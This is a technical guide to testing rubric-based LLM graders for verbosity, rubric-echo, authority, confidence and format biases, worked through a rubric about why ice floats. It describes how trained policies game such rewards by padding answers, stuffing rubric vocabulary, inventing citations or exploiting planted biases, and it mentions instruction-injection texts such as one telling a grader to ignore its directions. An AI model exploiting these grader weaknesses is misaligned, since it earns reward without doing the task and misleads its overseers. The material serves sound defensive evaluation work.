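An answer can't always fail one criterion without failing another, although the grid treats them as separate. Suppose the rubric also had the criterion "explains that the open lattice makes ice less dense". An answer that describes the lattice but leaves out its effect on density fails only this new criterion. But deleting the lattice from the answer breaks both the new criterion and the one that requires the lattice. The tester should mark both cells as expected changes in advance, or a correct grader will appear to have spill-over.

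Hu and colleagues handled this by arranging their criteria in a tree. Fluency includes grammar, for example, so a spelling mistake should lower both scores. They also asked people which criteria each edit should affect. With the most detailed definitions, people's responses matched the tree 94.4% of the time.

Splitting can create such a dependency. Ice that takes up more volume than the water it froze from must be less dense, so an answer that keeps the 9% figure still implies the lower density after the tester deletes that fact. The density criterion can fail alone only if it requires an explicit statement. If an inference is enough, the tester has to delete both facts and expect both marks to change. The two criteria also give credit twice for much the same knowledge, so the developer may prefer to merge them again.

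## Testing for padding and repeated rubric wording

Each variant in the ablation grid removes or changes something that a criterion asks for. Padding adds text instead, so an answer can double in length and still meet every criterion. Whether the added text deserves credit depends on what it contains and what the rubric asks for. Testers therefore need to separate useful detail from filler before they can tell whether a grader favours long answers for their length, an error known as *verbosity bias*.

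### Four kinds of added text

The table separates irrelevant text, repetition, extra detail and wording repeated from the rubric, which people often treat as one problem. It shows an example of each added to two base answers about ice. The full answer scores 15/15, and a copy without the lattice explanation scores 11/15. Extra detail has two rows because the rubric includes some details and not others.

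| Kind of text | Added sentence | Full answer should score | Answer without the lattice should score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but irrelevant | Antarctica holds most of the world's ice. | 15/15 | 11/15 |
| Repetition | As noted above, ice is less dense than water and takes up about 9% more volume. | 15/15 | 11/15 |
| Relevant detail outside the rubric | About nine-tenths of an iceberg lies below the surface. | 15/15 | 11/15 |
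| Relevant detail that the rubric asks for | In ice, hydrogen bonds hold the molecules in an open lattice. | 15/15 | 15/15 |
| Echo of a criterion | This answer explains the lattice. | 15/15 | 11/15 |

Only the lattice sentence should raise a score, and only when the answer doesn't already contain it. Without it in the test set, a grader that never raises a score for added text would look perfect. The iceberg sentence earns no points under this rubric, but many readers would welcome it, so penalizing it for length alone would be a mistake.

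The echo must be worded carefully so that it names a criterion's topic without making its claim. An answer that copied the criterion itself, "hydrogen bonds hold the molecules in an open lattice", would state the required fact and deserve the 4 points.

Testers need both a full base answer and an incomplete one. The full answer already has every point, so they can use it only to check whether added text lowers the score. They need the incomplete answer to check whether added text earns undeserved points.

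### Why a perfect grader gives padded answers full marks

Suppose an answer contains every required fact about ice, followed by five paragraphs on Antarctica, ice hockey and refrigerators. A perfect grader marks the three positive criteria as met and finds no mention of trapped air:

reward = (5 + 4 + 2 + 4) ÷ 15 = 1

Fifty paragraphs of padding would give the same result. When a criterion only requires an answer to contain something, adding true text can change "not met" to "met" but never the reverse. The ice rubric also has a negative criterion, but the padding doesn't trigger it. Changing the formula doesn't help either. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch) subtracts penalties from the positive points and divides by the positive weights alone, which gives the padded answer 11/11.

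Padding can even raise an answer's expected score. The policy doesn't have access to the rubric, so it can't reliably select only the details that earn points. Adding a fact with a 10% chance of meeting an unmet 2-point criterion gains 0.2 points on average, and there is no penalty if it misses. Training can therefore favour answers that mention everything remotely relevant, even if the grader never makes a mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues saw completeness rise and conciseness fall in policies trained on rubrics.

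Instructions for writing rubrics encourage this imbalance. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) prompts a model to consider everything a perfect answer would include and write a criterion for each element. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is also much easier to list what should appear than every way an answer could become bloated or go off topic. Even in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, 76.1% of the weight rewards the presence of something, and 22.5% rewards correctness or the absence of a fault.

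The grading prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) makes length irrelevant to the score. This is a sensible defence against verbosity bias, and it protects answers that need to be long. But if the rubric doesn't penalise padding either, nothing in the reward discourages it.

### Graders that have to judge length

A criterion against irrelevant text would close the gap in the rubric if the grader can apply it. In the test of *Autorubric* on 100 chatbot conversations, one criterion was whether each answer was too brief, too verbose or about right. Gemini 3 Flash identified 14 of the 20 answers that were too brief but only 2 of the 14 that were too verbose. It rated 11 of the other 12 about right. Its overall accuracy on this criterion was 81%, compared with the 66% it would have scored by answering "about right" every time. The labels are also debatable, because in a second annotation pass over half of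 the conversations, agreement with the original labels was lower on length than on any other criterion.

Graders can also mistake useful detail for padding. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a model reviews its own verbosity scores, where 2 means moderate length with useful detail and 4 means dramatic padding. It had given a 4 to an answer whose correct score was 2, and later concluded that the explanation was long but useful. A tester who adds a length criterion should therefore test it on both the Antarctica sentence and the iceberg sentence.

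Other criteria can outweigh a conciseness criterion even when it works. Rao and Callison-Burch had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, review ten scientific papers, then had another model revise Llama's instructions based on the criteria that the reviews failed. The average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, but the share of reviews that met the conciseness criterion fell from 100% to 50%. With instructions curated by an expert, the average score was 0.82 and every review met the conciseness criterion.

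### Increasing the amount step by step

A single padded copy shows whether a grader reacts to that much padding, but not how much it takes to lower the score. In *RubricRobustness* (2026), Sharma, Kenstler and Liu damaged answers by increasing amounts, reversing the meaning of statements, deleting parts at random or adding irrelevant text. They measured how the scores changed on HealthBench and on WildBench, a general benchmark based on real users' requests.

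Reversed statements lowered the scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect, and often had to affect over 35% of the sentences before the score fell by 25%.

In a dose-response design, pharmacologists give increasing doses of a drug and measure the effect of each. A tester can apply the same design to a rubric grader.

1. Choose several doses, such as 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the sentences.
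2. At each dose, pick the sentences at random and make several copies with different picks. One sentence may be worth 5 points and another none.
3. Work out the correct score of every copy from the rubric.
4. Grade the copies, then plot the average score against the dose, next to the correct average.
5. Record the slope and the smallest dose that lowers the score by a chosen amount.

The correct averages matter because a perfect grader doesn't always produce a steep line. Suppose the full answer about ice has three sentences, one for each positive criterion.

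| Sentences affected | Correct average if reversed or deleted | Correct score if each gains an irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 15/15 | 15/15 |
| 1 of 3 | 11.3/15 | 15/15 |
| 2 of 3 | 7.7/15 | 15/15 |
| 3 of 3 | 4/15 | 15/15 |

Over the whole range, reversal should lower the reward from 1 to 0.27, a slope of −0.73. A grader with a slope of −0.38 on these copies would deduct only about half the points it should. The same slope could be correct for other answers, because answers that start with a reward of 0.5 can lose only half as much, and real answers contain sentences that no criterion covers. For the same reasons, the difference between −0.38 and −0.55 doesn't show that WildBench has the better grader.

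If a rubric has no criterion against irrelevant text, adding such text shouldn't change the score, so some of the insensitivity that Sharma and colleagues found may come from the rubrics rather than the graders. They recommend these tests for checking what a rubric covers. A tester can separate the two causes by adding a criterion against irrelevant text and repeating the test. If the score still doesn't change as padding is added, the grader isn't detecting the padding.

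The shape of the line also matters. If the score stays level up to a dose of 35% and then drops, a policy could pad its answers by about a third without losing points. A steady decline would discourage even the first irrelevant sentence.

### Sentences that echo the rubric

*Keyword stuffing* means filling an answer with the terms that a scorer checks for. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) gives an example in which the task is to describe a company in under 50 words, using "innovation" at least three times. The scorer is a simple program that only counts the word, so it passes an answer that uses "innovation" four times while explaining that the products break and the customers leave.

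Similar tricks can work on language models, even though they process more than single words. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes AI agents that check contracts for clauses that break company policy and explain each decision. One language model judged whether the explanation matched a human reviewer's, and an optimiser model rewrote the agent's instructions to raise the score. The optimiser made the agent start every explanation with a fixed preamble full of vocabulary the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding faulty clauses. Most of Wahi's policy suites had fewer than 20 cases, so the percentages are rough, but a jump this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

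A judge that looks for particular words can also reject good answers that lack them. In another of Wahi's cases, the agent and the human reviewer flagged the same clause as invalid for different but compatible reasons, and the judge failed the agent because the agent's explanation lacked an expected phrase. Each echo variant should therefore be paired with an answer that meets the criterion in different words.

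Developers can tell the grader to ignore keywords, as in one *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) prompt to judge "meaning and evidence, not keyword presence". Such an instruction is worth including, but developers can only find out whether the grader follows it by testing. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits from their training runs and found that, despite the strict grading prompt, 21.1% had gone to answers that touched on a criterion's topic without making the required claim.

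Answers that repeat the rubric's wording can also earn points through partial credit. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a grader choosing among five labels marked many irrelevant answers "partially correct".

If the grader fails the echo tests, the developer will probably reword its prompt and retest, and may end up with a prompt that works only on those examples. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 directories of code until its scores exactly matched the reference scores on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. If the result on the original 15 held, the judge agreed on only about 41% of the other 39. Overfitting may not explain the whole gap, because senior engineers had scored only those 15 directories, and a model calibrated to their scores had labelled the rest. The gap is still a good reason to hold back some echo variants while revising the prompt.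 Rewording also may not help much. Four revisions of Wahi's judging instructions left agreement on the full set between 42.6% and 46.3%, and the increase to 51.9% came from making the judge write its reasons before its score.

### Length-matched controls

An echo adds both length and rubric vocabulary to an answer, and either could raise the score. To tell the two effects apart, the tester adds the same number of words in the same place, but varies their content. In the invented results below, two graders each graded five versions of the answer that lacks the lattice explanation, 20 times per version. The percentages show how often each grader credited the lattice criterion.

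| Text added at the end | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5% |
| 12 irrelevant words | 40% | 5% |
| 12 words of repetition | 45% | 10% |
| 12-word echo of the criterion | 40% | 60% |
| 12-word lattice explanation | 100% | 100% |

Grader A responds to any extra length, while grader B responds to words from the criterion. Without the tests that add irrelevant or repeated text, the two would look almost equally vulnerable to echoed rubric wording. Differences of 5 points mean little here, since each is a single grading out of 20.

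*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reports a similar experiment on 545 student answers to questions about difficult situations, such as a conflict between two leaders of a group project. GPT-5 models identified relevant features of each answer, and a statistical model fitted to human ratings converted these features into a score from 1 to 5. The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

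| Text added | Average words | Average score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.0 | 3.11 | – |
| A second copy of the answer | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill under test | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A summary of the situation | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A stock promise to be respectful and non-judgmental | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

The results count against a simple length bias, because the summary added about 42 words and had no effect on average, while the stock promise added 12 and raised the score slightly. Part of that rise may be fair, since the promise does say something relevant. Naming the skill, which comes close to repeating the rubric's wording, did not raise the score.

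Scores from older systems were easier to inflate. Walsh and Ivan cite 2002 research in which repeated paragraphs raised essay scores, and a 2025 experiment by Ravindran and Choi in which duplicating the whole answer added 0.93 points on a 1-to-6 scale. The newer system lowered the score of duplicated answers. Walsh and Ivan see this as a sensible response to a less clear answer. Under the ice rubric, however, the same drop would be an error because the answer still contains every required fact.

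These results are encouraging, but the researchers work for the company that runs the assessment, the system isn't a pure rubric grader, and an average change near zero can hide rises and falls that cancel out. Another of their tests suggests that irrelevant text is harder to catch when it is closely related to the question. Answers written for a different question averaged 2.38 if that question covered the same skill and 1.69 if it covered a different one. For the ice question, a true paragraph about how water boils would therefore be a stricter test than one about ice hockey.

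### A training run with shorter answers

Training on rubric scores doesn't always make answers longer. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to follow detailed instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash grading its answers against about seven expert-written criteria per task. After 25 of 50 training steps, the average score on 81 validation tasks had risen from 0.756 to 0.795, and the average answer had shrunk 33%, from 1,097 tokens to 733.

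The rubrics may explain why answers didn't grow as they did in other runs. The largest gains were on criteria for style, phrasing and format, and padding can violate a criterion that limits length or prescribes a layout. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test this explanation, and they list verbosity bias among the problems that *Autorubric* doesn't yet address.

The decrease in length also depends on when in training it is measured. The researchers chose step 25 because it had the highest validation score of the ten checkpoints they checked. In the training batches, answers averaged 782 tokens in the third of five passes through the data and 1,452 in the fifth. The average training score fell from 0.825 to 0.698 over the same period, so the longer answers weren't earning more reward. The improvement at step 25 is also uncertain. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new answers from the original and trained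 models, the trained model scored only 0.023 higher, a difference small enough to be chance.

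## Testing for confident tone, false citations and claimed expertise

A policy can make an answer sound more reliable with only a few words, for example by calling a claim indisputable, citing a journal article or claiming to be a physicist. A grader has *authority bias* if it gives undeserved credit for sources and claimed expertise, and *confidence bias* if it prefers assertive wording to hedges such as "possibly". To test for either bias, a tester has to separate how an answer is presented from the evidence it contains.

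### Crossing correct and wrong claims with two tones

Suppose a grader gives an assertive wrong answer almost the same score as a plain correct one. The tone may have raised the wrong answer's score, or the grader may simply have trouble with the lattice criterion. In a *crossed design*, the tester writes both claims in both tones, which makes four versions:

| | Plain | Assertive |
|---|---|---|
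| Correct claim | In ice, hydrogen bonds hold the molecules in an open lattice. | It is beyond dispute that in ice, hydrogen bonds hold the molecules in an open lattice. |
| Wrong claim | In ice, hydrogen bonds pull the molecules closer together than in liquid water. | It is beyond dispute that in ice, hydrogen bonds pull the molecules closer together than in liquid water. |

The rest of the full answer stays the same, so both correct versions should score 15/15 and both wrong versions 11/15. The next table gives invented average scores from 20 gradings of each version.

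| | Plain | Assertive | Gain from tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claim | 14.6 | 15.0 | 0.4 |
| Wrong claim | 11.4 | 13.4 | 2.0 |
| Gain from being correct | 3.2 | 1.6 | |

The average gain from tone is (0.4 + 2.0) ÷ 2 = 1.2 points, and it should be 0. The average gain from being correct is (3.2 + 1.6) ÷ 2 = 2.4 points, and it should be 4. These averages understate the problem because the correct answer already had nearly full marks, so its score had little room to rise. With the assertive tone, the wrong claim received the 4-point lattice credit in 10 more of the 20 gradings. The assertive tone also halved the gain from being correct, from 3.2 points to 1.6. The effect of tone is therefore worth reporting separately for correct and wrong claims.

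The assertive versions are also five words longer, so the plain versions need a neutral opening of the same length, such as "To answer the question above".

### Tests on language models as judges

Published experiments usually leave out part of this design, which limits what they can show. According to Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Justice or Prejudice?*, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that fabricated citations could disrupt language models' judgments. Ye's team then tested six judges of the time on 150 pairs of answers, adding a fake citation to the weaker answer in each pair. They measured how often a judge kept its original choice with the fake citation added, and how often it did so when it judged an unaltered pair twice.

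ChatGPT kept its choice in 66.2% of cases after the fake citation appeared and in 90.6% when the test was repeated unchanged, so the citation had a large effect. For GPT-4-Turbo the figures were 84.6% and 85.6%, so most of its changes were probably ordinary instability. These figures don't show whether the changed choices went towards the answer with the fake citation or away from it. Book references and quotations swayed the judges more than web addresses did.

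*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested claimed expertise. GPT-4o wrote faulty solutions to maths problems from six collections, and four judges scored them from 0 to 5 with and without a persuasive sentence. The sentence "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly" raised the average score in 18 of 24 comparisons, one for each judge on each collection. The average rise in those 18 was 2.49%, or less than 0.1 points on a score of 3.5. This average overstates the effect because it leaves out the other six comparisons. An appeal to the judge's own past assessments was more effective, raising the score in 22 comparisons by an average of 3.55%. The experiment included no correct solutions, so it can't show whether such sentences raise every score or make judges worse at telling correct solutions from faulty ones.

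Yin, Wu and colleagues tested newer models in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026). For each bias, they took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions, and asked judges to pick the correct answer from a pair. To test authority bias, they used a language model to add invented citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer. To test confidence bias, they used it to make the wrong answer sound assertive and the correct one hesitant. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct answer. The last column shows the results when the prompt included a warning that citations and jargon don't make a claim true.

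| Judge | Wrong answer is assertive | Wrong answer has fake citations | Fake citations, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Gemma did no better than chance on the pairs with fake citations. The team didn't report how the judges did on unaltered pairs, so some of the mistakes could reflect missing knowledge. But the judges did much better on the assertive answers, which came from the same collection of questions, so missing knowledge probably explains only a small part of the difference. The confidence results may slightly overstate how well the judges did, because one of the "hesitant" correct answers the team printed contains no hedge.

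The warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 mistakes, while asking Claude to review its own decision for bias corrected only 28. One mistake that the review failed to correct involved a question about what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. Claude noted that the paper was fraudulent but kept the answer that cited it because that answer addressed the question more directly.

However, a warning like this could make a grader penalize every citation. Yin and colleagues never attached a citation to a correct answer, so their test can't detect this problem. A developer who adds such a warning should rerun all four versions of the crossed design and check that the correct, assertive answer doesn't lose marks.

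### Constructing each probe

The table gives a probe for each signal. Some probes start from the full answer, which scores 15/15, and the others start from a copy without a correct lattice explanation, which scores 11/15.

| Probe | Change to the answer | Correct score | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty added | No lattice explanation; add "This settles the question beyond doubt." | 11/15 | The rubric |
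| Certainty removed | Full answer; put "I think" before the lattice explanation | 15/15 | The rubric and a rule on hedged claims |
| Justified hedge | Full answer; add that the 9% figure varies slightly with temperature and pressure | 15/15 | Some knowledge of the subject |
| Self-praise | No lattice explanation; add "This is a complete and rigorous explanation." | 11/15 | The rubric |
| Claimed profession | No lattice explanation; add "As a physical chemist, I can confirm this." | 11/15 | The rubric |
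| Invented paper | Reverse the lattice explanation and cite an invented article for it | 11/15 | The rubric; search only to establish that the article doesn't exist |
| Real paper that doesn't support the claim | Full answer; cite a real article on glacier movement for the 4 °C figure | 15/15 | The article's text, but only if the rubric asks for a source |
| Technical language in place of an answer | Replace the lattice explanation with "The difference follows from intermolecular configurational geometry." | 11/15 | The rubric |

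The last probe resembles the adversarial answers in Yu and colleagues' audit, which described an answer in learned terms without giving it.

Hedging needs the most care because some hedges change the claim. "I think hydrogen bonds hold the molecules in an open lattice" still gives a specific explanation, but "The molecules may move apart or closer together" does not and should earn nothing on the lattice criterion. If a grader refuses credit for both, the policy will learn to sound certain even when it has no grounds to. People seem able to tell the two kinds of hedge apart. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), human judges were right 87.3% of the time on answers without markers of certainty or uncertainty, 87.3% on answers with added certainty and 87.0% on hedged answers. The language models in the same study gave hedged answers lower scores.

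A test for self-praise needs a variant that contains it and a base answer that doesn't. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* plants a known bias in a reward using a separate judge that returns 1 if an answer contains explicit self-praise and 0 otherwise. The same kind of judge could check a tester's variants.

### When a false citation should simply earn no credit

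A grader without search can't check whether an obscure article exists. If it deducted points for every article it didn't recognise, it would also mark down answers with genuine references. It should therefore score the claim against the rubric as if the citation weren't there. A correct lattice explanation that cites an invented paper should still score 15/15.

A developer who wants the policy to cite sources has to add a criterion such as "cites a source that supports the 9% figure", worth 3 points. A full answer then scores 18/18 with a supporting source and 15/18 with none. An invented source also scores 15/18 if the grader rejects it, so the policy can gain 3 points by inventing one and has no points to lose. A negative criterion, "cites a source that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim", with a weight of −3, removes that incentive. The full answer now scores 21/21 with a supporting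 source, 18/21 with none and 15/21 with an invented one.

These criteria depend on the grader's ability to check sources, and search alone may not be enough. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a test in which 13 models with online search classified 100 references, half of them invalid. Their average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56%, but it rejected 88% of the valid references along with all 50 invalid ones. A test set of invented papers therefore needs an equal number of real ones.

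It also helps to test both true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) did this with 220,564 prompts and seven models. Both kinds of citation made the models hallucinate more, and fabricated citations on true claims caused the largest increase, 3 to 22 percentage points. A tester who attaches fabricated citations only to false claims would miss this combination. Journal prestige and author names hardly mattered, so varying them is a low priority. The study measured hallucination rather than grading, so a grader may behave differently.

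Checking whether a paper supports a claim requires the paper's text. In an example from *DeepFact* (2026), an altered sentence cites a real study of 245 language learners but wrongly gives grit as the main factor in their listening scores. A search would confirm that the study exists, but only reading it would reveal the error. Such errors seem to be more common than invented sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts the share of fabricated web addresses at 3–13%, while *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites research in which only 40–80% of research agents' citations were accurate. The two figures measure different things, but they are a good reason to put at least as many non-supporting citations as invented ones in the test answers.

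The grader also needs a way to record when it couldn't check a citation. The citation prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) separates supported, partly supported and contradicted claims from those with too little material to judge or no citation. If the grader can't obtain a source, that doesn't count as a contradiction. The grader judges separately whether the claim is true, since a true claim can have a bad citation.

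### Graders of long research reports

A false claim can also cite a page that supports it. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this in examining how language models grade long reports by AI research agents. Many benchmarks check whether each cited page supports its claim, but a report can pass every such check and still be wrong because its sources are outdated or unreliable.

Ben Avraham and colleagues chose 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. For each, they generated one report with information up to December 2025 and another that simulated a cutoff in January 2025. On an existing benchmark, the average comprehensiveness score was 50.02 for the current reports and 50.04 for the outdated ones. They conclude that a grader needs the same tools as the agent it grades. Their method searches for evidence without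 relying on the report's citations, and it also scores the reputation of the websites cited. A policy could exploit the reputation score by citing prestigious sites that don't support its claims, so that score should count only for citations that pass a support check.

Better rubrics can also help graders catch factual errors. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors, keeping the fluent style and structure. In terms of the crossed design, this varied the content and held the manner fixed. Grading the same pairs of original and altered reports with a different set of rubrics reduced the share of undetected corruptions from 13.20% to 6.13%. These figures count a tie as half a miss, so the grader may have failed to prefer the original in up to twice as many pairs.

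### If confidence and citations often accompany quality

One objection to these tests is that they penalise graders for sensible inferences. People who know a subject tend to speak more confidently and can name their sources, so a grader that can't verify a claim may do better by using these signals. This can be true on a fixed set of answers. Suppose 80% of a policy's assertive answers are right, but only 50% of its hedged ones are. A grader that can't check the facts will pick more correct answers if it favours the assertive ones.

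But a reward has to keep working as training changes the policy, and as with length, training encourages the policy to break the correlation between assertive tone and correctness. If the policy makes every answer assertive without becoming more accurate, only 65% of its assertive answers are right, but the grader still rewards them as if 80% were.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found a similar gap between a judge's approval and correctness when language models learned school maths from a judge that had no reference answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. The models had little room to reason, and their errors were plausible in general rather than specifically confident or well cited, so the size of the gap may differ in other settings.

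A signal's correlation with good answers may even help a policy learn to exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes six training runs in which a policy learned to exploit a planted bias. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 116 when the rewarded habit was about as common in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, but not until steps 460 and 478 when its odds were about half as high in successful answers. Six runs can't establish a general rule, but they give no reason to treat a signal as safe just because good answers often contain it.

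Developers can still reward what makes these signals useful by writing criteria that a grader can check, such as "cites a source that supports the 9% figure" or "states that the figure varies with temperature". A criterion like "sounds authoritative" rewards the tone itself.

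## Testing for changes of format and wording

An *invariance test* checks whether a neutral variant of an answer, such as a bulleted copy or one with a few synonyms, gets the same score as its base, as it should. Because graders are noisy, a tester has to measure how often marks change when the same text is graded again before attributing a changed mark to the new format.

### Measuring the grader's own noise

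*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes four coding agents that made the same effective change to a default setting in Django, a web framework, and changed nothing else. The judge scored three of the patches 0.76 and the other 0.24. A tester who had produced the low-scoring patch by changing the layout of another would have blamed the layout for the difference.

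A grader's *noise floor* is how often it changes its marks on identical text. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output, but setting it to zero doesn't always remove this noise. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran every comparison ten times at temperature zero with four judges on one cloud platform. On a set of difficult prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%, so even models from one developer can differ widely.

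An average can also hide large differences between questions. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose between the same two good answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks, and calculated a flip rate:

flip rate = 1 − (number of times the most common verdict appeared ÷ number of gradings)

The average flip rate was 13.6%, but each judge had at least eight tasks with no flips and at least eight with a rate above 20%. The order of the two answers varied at random, so some flips may be due to their position. Testers should measure the noise on their own base answers, since an average from other questions could be very different.

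The rubric also affects how much a grader's marks vary between runs. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 graded 200 yes-or-no criteria five times each. Its marks varied on 2% of the criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those written by a smaller Qwen model. Marks vary more on graded scales. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, a grader gave the same label in all ten runs for 85.6% of answers when it had two labels, but for 54% when it had five.

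The form in which the grader receives an answer can also add noise. *RubricCraft* (2026) reports three gradings of 242 spreadsheet outputs from GPT-6 Astra. With the study's own rubrics, 14.5% to 16.5% of the pass-or-fail verdicts changed between gradings. Recalculating the spreadsheets in Excel before grading roughly halved that share.

Grading the same answer repeatedly can't reveal a bias, because a grader that refuses credit for bulleted explanations will refuse it every time. *LLM Judges as Raters* states that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". To find the bias, the tester also has to grade a neutral variant, which changes the answer's format or wording but not its content.

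### Comparing a change with the noise

Suppose a grader credits the lattice criterion in 90% of gradings of the full answer about ice. Its flip rate is 10%, but two separate gradings will disagree more often than that, because either one can be the exception:

chance of disagreement = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

If a tester grades 100 such answers once in prose and once as bulleted lists, about 18 marks will change even if the bullets have no effect. The tester should therefore grade the prose versions twice and check whether marks change more often between prose and bullets than between the two prose gradings.

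For a single base answer, repeated grading gives a clearer result:

1. Grade the base answer and the neutral variant 20 times each, alternating between them so that a change in the serving software affects both.
2. For each criterion, compare how often the grader credited the two versions.
3. Compare the average totals.

In an invented example, the grader credits the 4-point lattice criterion in 19 of 20 gradings of the prose answer and 12 of 20 gradings of the bulleted copy. If the other marks don't change, the average total falls by 7 × 4 ÷ 20 = 1.4 points. To see whether noise could explain the gap, the tester can randomly split the 40 marks into two groups of 20 many times. A gap of at least seven credits would appear in about 2% of random splits, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

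A tester who tries 11 variants on four criteria makes 44 comparisons, though, and about one of them could look this unusual by chance, so it's worth grading any suspicious variant again before changing the grader. The totals can also hide changes that cancel out, as in the ablation grid.

### Making and checking neutral variants

| Change | How to make it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list | Put each sentence on its own line after a bullet | Every sentence is still there |
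| Headings | Add a short heading above each point | The headings name topics without stating facts |
| Bold | Put one phrase per sentence in bold | The words are identical |
| Table | Move the facts into a two-column table | The table still shows how the facts are connected |
| Markdown removed | Strip the markup with a program | The words are identical, and any code still works |
| Spacing | Add blank lines, spaces or indentation | The text is identical apart from the spaces |
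| Order of points | Move the 4 °C sentence to the start | "This" and "therefore" still refer to the right thing |
| Typing errors | Swap neighbouring letters in a few words | Numbers, units and key terms are intact |
| Synonyms | Replace a few verbs and adjectives | Each new word fits its sentence |
| Paraphrase | Have a language model reword every sentence | Each claim matches the original |
| Translation there and back | Translate the answer into another language, then back | The translator has not lost, added or corrected a claim |

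A program can check most of the layout changes by removing the markup and comparing the words. Wording changes need the same label checks as planted flaws.

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), a program finds the verbs and adjectives in a grading prompt and excludes a list of protected keywords, then a language model replaces five of the remaining words with synonyms. The method also suits answers. For the ice question, the protected words would include "dense", "hydrogen", "bonds" and "lattice".

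Translation is riskier when the base answer contains an error. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) warns that a translation can silently correct the weaker answer in a pair, which makes the label wrong. For example, if a translator changed "0 °C" back to "4 °C", the grader would be right to award the 2 points.

It's best to test headings, lists and bold separately before combining them, because they often occur together in ordinary answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed 137,113 comparisons by users of a French chatbot site and found that bold text had the strongest association with winning. The estimated associations for headings and lists each fell by about 60% once the analysis accounted for the other kinds of formatting.

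### When a change is not neutral

If the prompt asks for one paragraph, a bulleted list breaks the instruction and can deserve a lower score. If neither the prompt nor the rubric mentions format, the same list should not affect the score. When the rubric has a criterion for readability, removing the headings from a long report can also lower the expected score, because the report may be harder to follow.

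Reordering an answer's points is safe only when they are independent. An answer can give the 4 °C fact before or after the density fact, but "this is why ice floats" makes no sense before the explanation it refers to. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses shuffled sentences as a flaw to test whether judges notice the loss of coherence.

Small changes of wording can alter facts too. "Ice is less heavy than water" doesn't mean the same as "ice is less dense than water", because a large block of ice weighs more than a glass of water. A typing error that turns 4 °C into 40 °C makes the number wrong, and extra indentation can break a Python program.

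### Injected instructions and synonyms in school science

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* tested Qwen 2.5-72B on SciEntsBank, a collection of students' short answers to science questions. The grader received a reference answer and a set of labels. Its label matched the human label on 76% of answers when there were two labels and 57% when there were five.

To test whether the grader could be manipulated, the researchers replaced students' answers with fixed texts, such as an instruction to ignore the directions and mark the answer correct. The grader rejected over 90% of the replacements in every category. It rejected a text describing itself as well organised 95.2% of the time, but gave full or partial credit to the single word "solution" 9.6% of the time.

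Automatic synonym replacement lowered the grader's performance more than any other change to wording or spelling. Typing errors and simulated text-scanning errors also lowered it, while paraphrasing had little effect or helped slightly.

But some of these synonym variants didn't preserve the original meaning. The program changed one student's correct answer, "The motor will go on", to "The alarm will go off", which the grader rightly rejected. In another answer, the replacements produced the phrase "none others them same materials". The grader rejected that too, but wrote that the student had named quartz, a word that appeared nowhere in the answer. Paraphrasing had only a small effect, even though it changes more of the wording than replacing a few words with synonyms does. This suggests that much of the damage from the synonym variants came from lost meaning.

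### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

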